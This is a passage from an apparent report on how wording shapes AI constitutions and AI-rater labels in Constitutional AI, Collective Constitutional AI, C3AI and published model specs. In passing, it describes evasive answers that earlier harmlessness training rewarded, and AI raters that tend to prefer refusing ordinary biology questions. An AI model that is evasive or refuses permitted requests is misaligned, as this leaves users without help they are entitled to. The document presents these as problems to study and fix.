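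Newer and larger models may do better on such edits, but a model can react in the right direction and still not react as people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* averages over question forms and answer orders, so its results mostly reflect changes in the case itself. Its 132 human participants became 12.2 points more willing to break a moral rule when the person who would benefit was close to the agent, and 8.3 points more willing when the scenario spelled out the benefits. Most of the 22 models also became more willing to break the rule, but they typically reacted most to the benefits.

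A developer can use the same distinction to check whether an AI rater has a good reason for answering "permissible" and "blame" questions differently. In the job reference case, if the user hid the theft from the assistant, that should reduce the blame for writing the misleading letter (A) without necessarily making it permissible. Reversing the order of the answer options should change neither judgement. The model is probably responding to the meaning of the questions if the gap between its answers depends on what the assistant knew, but a gap that appears only when "no" comes last is a response habit.

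The check requires asking each question in several layouts and averaging the answers before comparing wordings. This is easier with AI raters than with people, because a developer can show a model each version in a separate session, where it has no memory of the others.

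## Whether a written constitution avoids the problem

A written constitution can replace many separate answers from human raters, but wording can still matter. A developer who writes down "don't help users deceive other people" doesn't need to ask human raters whether the assistant should write the misleading job reference (A), or whether writing it is permissible, because an AI rater can apply the sentence to this request and thousands of others. Somebody still has to choose the document's words, and in the methods that researchers have described in most detail, each principle becomes a question for an AI rater before it affects the reward model.

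### How a principle becomes a question

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers had a model answer provocative requests, criticise its answers using a principle, and rewrite them. They fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote two replies to each request, and an AI rater chose between them. The rater received the conversation, one principle, the two replies as lettered options, and the words "The answer is:".

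The researchers recorded the probability the rater gave each letter, not just which one it chose. If it gave one letter 0.2 and the other 0.6, they rescaled these to 25% and 75% and used those as the label. They made 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

A principle in this format can contain more than one question. One of the 16 principles begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continues with an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. For the job-reference request, a refusal (C) might be less harmful, but a friendly person might well offer the accurate letter (B).

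For each comparison, the researchers drew one of the 16 principles at random. They found that this made the reward model more robust than using a single principle, probably because the quirks of any one wording mattered less. But the reward model was given only the conversation and the replies, so the principle became hidden context, like an unrecorded question to human raters. Opposite preferences under different principles could therefore cancel out.

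The format also cannot express an absolute ban. If both replies help the user to deceive an employer, the rater must still prefer one, and training favours that reply over the other. When the researchers let the rater reason before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. They limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the finished model's replies less extreme. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a lead of only 0.41 points. A reply that breaks a strict prohibition could therefore receive the same small penalty as one that is merely less polite.

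The researchers reworded some of the principles to discourage "over-reactive" and accusatory replies. This seemed to them to improve the assistant's answers, although they didn't measure the improvement.

The researchers still needed people to test the finished models, and the wording of that task mattered too. In their earlier project, workers had chosen the more harmful or more harmless reply, which probably rewarded evasive answers. For the new tests, they told workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. The gap in harmlessness between models trained with human feedback for helpfulness alone and those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than before. The researchers attribute this to the new instruction, though they had also switched to a different supplier of workers.

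### From a public statement to a training principle

The effect of drafting is easiest to see in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project that published its intermediate versions. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a version of Claude. The participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, and had all heard of generative AI. They voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, all of which used "should", "shouldn't" or "should never". None used "must" or "may". This wording probably encouraged participants to write in the same style.

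One statement from the public changed as follows:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question on the screen | "What rules should our AI follow?" |
| Participant's statement | "AI should never control humans" |
| After merging with two similar statements | "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so" |
| Principle used in training | "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |

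The merger made two of the original statements stricter by changing "should not" to "should never". One of their writers had objected to an AI having "the ambition" to rule, which became "try to do so" in the merged version and was dropped from the training principle. The last step replaced a ban with a comparison, so a reply that controls the user slightly beats one that controls the user more, and no reply fails outright.

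Other statements became weaker in the same way. "The AI must respect human autonomy" became an instruction to choose the reply that "most respects human autonomy". The researchers wrote their own example about never giving information without being very confident of it. They changed the wording to "should not" when they merged duplicates, and to "least likely to" in the final principle.

A participant's command, "Never sexually harass", changed in meaning as well as strength. The moderators reworded it as "The AI should never sexually harass users", and the final principle is to prefer the reply "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This shifts the subject from what the AI does to how users would see it. An AI rater could judge, without contradiction, that a remark is not harassment but that some users would see it as harassment.

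Huang and colleagues made these changes because participants found statements about what the AI should do clearer, but the training method needed instructions that began "Choose the response that". The researchers tried to change the wording as little as possible. They also kept some limits in the principles on self-harm and unlawful acts, which both include a sentence that begins "Do NOT choose responses that". But if both replies explained how to commit a crime, the AI rater could not obey that sentence and still choose one.

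The comparison may have much the same effect as the ban. If most pairs include a reply that doesn't try to control people, thousands of comparisons will steadily push the assistant away from doing so. Nobody has tested this by training one model on bans and another on the matching comparisons. Participants voted only on the statements, so their agreement with "should never" is not evidence that they would accept "least likely to".

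### How wording could affect the vote

Wording could also decide which statements enter a constitution. Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cutoff at 0.723. If 84% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.71 and miss the cutoff. If softer wording led another 2% of each group to agree, it would score 0.74 and get in. A small shift in how readily people agree could therefore add a principle to the resulting constitution or remove one.

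The collective process multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, which gives the smaller group something close to a veto. Suppose one group contains 65% of the participants and all of them agree with a statement, while 60% of the other group do. Overall agreement is 86%, but the score is 0.60, so the statement fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right.

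Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who compared the models for harmlessness slightly favoured the one trained on Anthropic's constitution, which led by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Only about half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions, so these results don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content.

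### Positive and negative principles

Over half of the public's principles encouraged something good, while Anthropic's focused more on avoiding something bad. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this kind of framing matters. The researchers collected 185 principles from earlier constitutions, public statements and psychology, and had a language model rewrite each one to begin "The assistant should" and then "Choose the response that". A small model, Llama-3-8B, applied every principle to 1,800 pairs of replies from datasets of human preferences. Its choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time on average, against 50% by chance.

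Positively framed principles matched people's choices more often than negative ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). This means the odds of a match were 27% higher, although Kyrychenko and colleagues describe positive principles as 27% more likely to match. If a negative principle matched 55% of the time, its odds would be 55 to 45, and multiplying them by 1.27 gives a probability of about 61%, not 70%. Principles about traits, such as being reliable, matched people's choices slightly less often than principles about behaviour, with an odds ratio of 0.95, or a difference of about one percentage point.

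Even the six-point difference may not come from the framing. Two of the researchers sorted existing principles into positive and negative ones, so the two groups also differed in subject. The principle against giving financial advice, for example, matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time, presumably because most of the conversations were not about money. A fair test would compare many pairs of principles that differ only in framing, such as "most reliable" and "least unreliable".

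After fine-tuning, the pattern reversed. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had Llama-3-8B judge, for each principle, whether the fine-tuned model's reply or the original's followed it better. Eight of the ten principles on which the fine-tuned model did best were negative, including avoiding aggression, where it won 62.7% of comparisons. Eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive, including friendliness, where it won 25.7%. However, its lowest win rate, 23.3%, was on ethical sensitivity, which the researchers had labelled negative.

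They suggest that models find specific prohibitions easier to follow than abstract ideals. Another explanation is that all the training conversations came from a dataset about harmlessness, which could have taught the model to be cautious. Caution helps a reply win comparisons about avoiding aggression but not comparisons about friendliness, however the principle is worded.

Across all 58 principles, the new model won only 45.5% of comparisons with the model it started from, so according to this judge it followed its constitution less well on average. Yet its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.447 to 0.580, and a model trained on only 15 of the principles reached 0.679. Training on a constitution can evidently make a model safer without making it follow the written principles more closely, so a developer can't assume that a carefully worded principle will produce the behaviour it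 describes.

### Limits, defaults and permissions

Published AI constitutions no longer consist only of comparisons. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority on our vision for Claude". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the January 2026 version moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, but kept hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Azar also reports that Anthropic uses the document to rank replies and create synthetic training data. A hard constraint works like "must not", while a principle that Claude weighs against others is closer to "should".

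OpenAI also separates levels of authority in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises the structure as a five-level chain of command with "deontological" rules, meaning rules that set out the model's duties instead of leaving it to work out the best outcome. A rule's level then shows how binding it is, even if "should" appears at every level.

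A recommendation can still be vague. One line of the Model Spec reads "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." "Should" makes this weaker than a requirement, and "generally" allows exceptions without naming any. OpenAI cites the line as open to many interpretations, and acknowledges that people who interpret it differently would rank the same replies differently.

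Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which Huang and colleagues used for comparison, contains a good example of an explicit permission. One principle favours the reply that least gives the impression of medical expertise, then adds that "it is ok to discuss general questions about biology and medicine". This means the AI rater should not count ordinary discussion of biology against a reply. Without the permission, the rater would tend to prefer a refusal to discuss biology, because a refusal gives no impression of expertise.

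The public's constitution used in training has 75 principles, and none of them concerns how much blame an assistant deserves. One favours replies that admit flaws. Another favours replies "least likely to judge and condemn users", which is about the assistant blaming users.

In the current preface to its constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document's "ideals" because training is difficult, and promises to report the differences. That makes a shortfall something for the company to explain rather than an offence by Claude. Yet Anthropic also deliberately describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", which people normally use for agents they can praise or blame. A rater who knew the preface might reasonably blame a bad reply on the company alone, or on both the company and Claude.

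### Asking the public about replies instead of rules

For its 2025 survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI took almost the opposite approach to Huang and colleagues. Participants ranked replies by their own preference, explained their choices, and rated criteria for a good reply, without reading the document or voting on any rules. When OpenAI released the data, it explained that the size of each rating recorded how much the participant cared about that criterion. Someone may care a great deal about a friendly tone without thinking it compulsory, but the scale can't record that distinction.

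The 80% agreement between these rankings and those of a model applying the Model Spec is encouraging, but participants ranked replies by their own preferences, while the model ranked them by what the document called for. A participant who disagreed with the model might have rejected the principle, interpreted it differently, or liked a reply that they wouldn't want a company to require.

OpenAI tried to separate these cases by classing a proposed change as a clarification if participants wanted what the document was already meant to say but did not say clearly, and as a change of principle otherwise. A researcher or a reasoning model drafted the proposals from the participants' answers. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

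OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that only asking participants directly would settle whether it had understood them. Huang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, approved rules without seeing how a model would apply them. In both projects, staff or a model had to translate between judgements of replies and general rules, and the public didn't check the result.

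The choice of task could also change what people favour. OpenAI notes that its participants judged single prompts without considering wider effects such as mass political persuasion. Someone might like a persuasive political essay written for one user but oppose a rule allowing the assistant to write millions of them. The mine-train survey found a similar drop in approval when the question was about the engineers who program a robot rather than a single act by the robot.

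### What people gain from a document they can read

The best argument for a written constitution is that people can read it and find problems in its wording. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts a constitution's readable principles with the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. With human labels, a critic would have to infer the standard from tens of thousands of answers, often without knowing what the raters were asked. Huang and colleagues published the wording of the public's constitution at each stage, so anyone can see that "should never" became "least likely to".

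Wording mistakes are also easier to correct in a constitution. The developer can edit the text and run the AI rater again, whereas replacing a word like "permissible" on a rating form means collecting new labels from people. Anthropic originally developed the method partly to make revision faster.

People can read a constitution's principles without knowing how an AI rater will apply them. Coyne argues that Constitutional AI combines roles that usually conflict when developers use human raters. The designers choose principles that extend their own judgement, and the AI rater supplies evidence about what words like "harmful" mean, drawn from the text it has learned from. That evidence may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both, and the designers don't control which.

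Coyne thinks constitutional principles are specific enough to express some of the designers' preferences, whereas instructions to human raters, such as to avoid harm, are usually too thin. The principle about medical expertise is that specific. But under the public's constitution, the AI rater must also choose the reply with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" or the one that is "most acceptable". Such wording leaves nearly everything to the rater, whose answers can also depend on the layout of the question. "Most acceptable" also ranks replies by a word that normally marks a limit.

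Coyne thinks the public gives the collective version some authority, because a representative group chooses the principles and the AI rater extends that group's judgement instead of the designers'. The training principles weaken this claim somewhat, because the rater applied comparisons rather than the bans the group had approved.

Anthropic states that the current Claude constitution is written primarily for Claude and favours "precision over accessibility". That is sensible if Claude has to follow it, but the same document can't serve equally well as precise instructions for a model and as a text that everyone can understand and debate.

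Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise a more basic objection in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). According to MINT Research's summary, they argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give a controversial moral output enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree. Better wording wouldn't solve this, because people can understand a principle perfectly and still reject it.

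The high agreement that Huang and colleagues found doesn't answer Schuster and Kilov's objection, because the statements people voted on were abstract. On the study's measure of division, where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, which is a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone can support being "fair and impartial" while disagreeing about whether a fair assistant would mention the theft in the job reference. The objection applies to human raters as well, so it isn't a reason to return to rating forms.

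### Choices for the people who draft a constitution

The most useful change would be to keep limits separate from defaults during training as well as in the document. The AI rater should judge each reply separately against a limit, as people do when asked whether an act is "permissible", and should be able to reject both replies. Words such as "most" and "least" then do no harm when the rater ranks the replies that pass. "The AI must respect human autonomy" could then remain a requirement.

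Drafters should also say what can override a default. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) lists coherence among its criteria for a good constitution, meaning its principles don't contradict each other. Whether two principles conflict often depends on how strict they are. "Always respect the user's choices" and "always discourage self-harm" can't both be absolute, but they are compatible if discouraging self-harm is a limit and respecting choices is a default. If a principle uses a word like "generally", a few worked examples of where it applies and where it doesn't would probably help an AI rater more than further qualifiers.

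Each principle needs to state whose conduct and whose opinion it concerns. "Does this reply harass the user?" and "Would users see this reply as harassment?" are both reasonable questions, but a drafter should choose between them deliberately. Questions about blame belong in reviews of incidents, not in principles for ranking replies.

If members of the public helped write a principle, the developer should show them the final training instruction and a few replies it would favour or reject, then ask whether they still agree. The developer should also store the principle with every label the AI rater produces, just as it should store the question with a human rater's label.

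Before settling on the text, the developer could test pairs of principles that differ in a single word. One AI rater would label a set of replies using the principle "The assistant must not help users deceive others", and another copy would label the same replies using "should not" in place of "must not". If the labels matched, the drafters could stop debating that word. If some labels differed, people could read those replies to see how the word had changed the labels, then decide which set they had meant.
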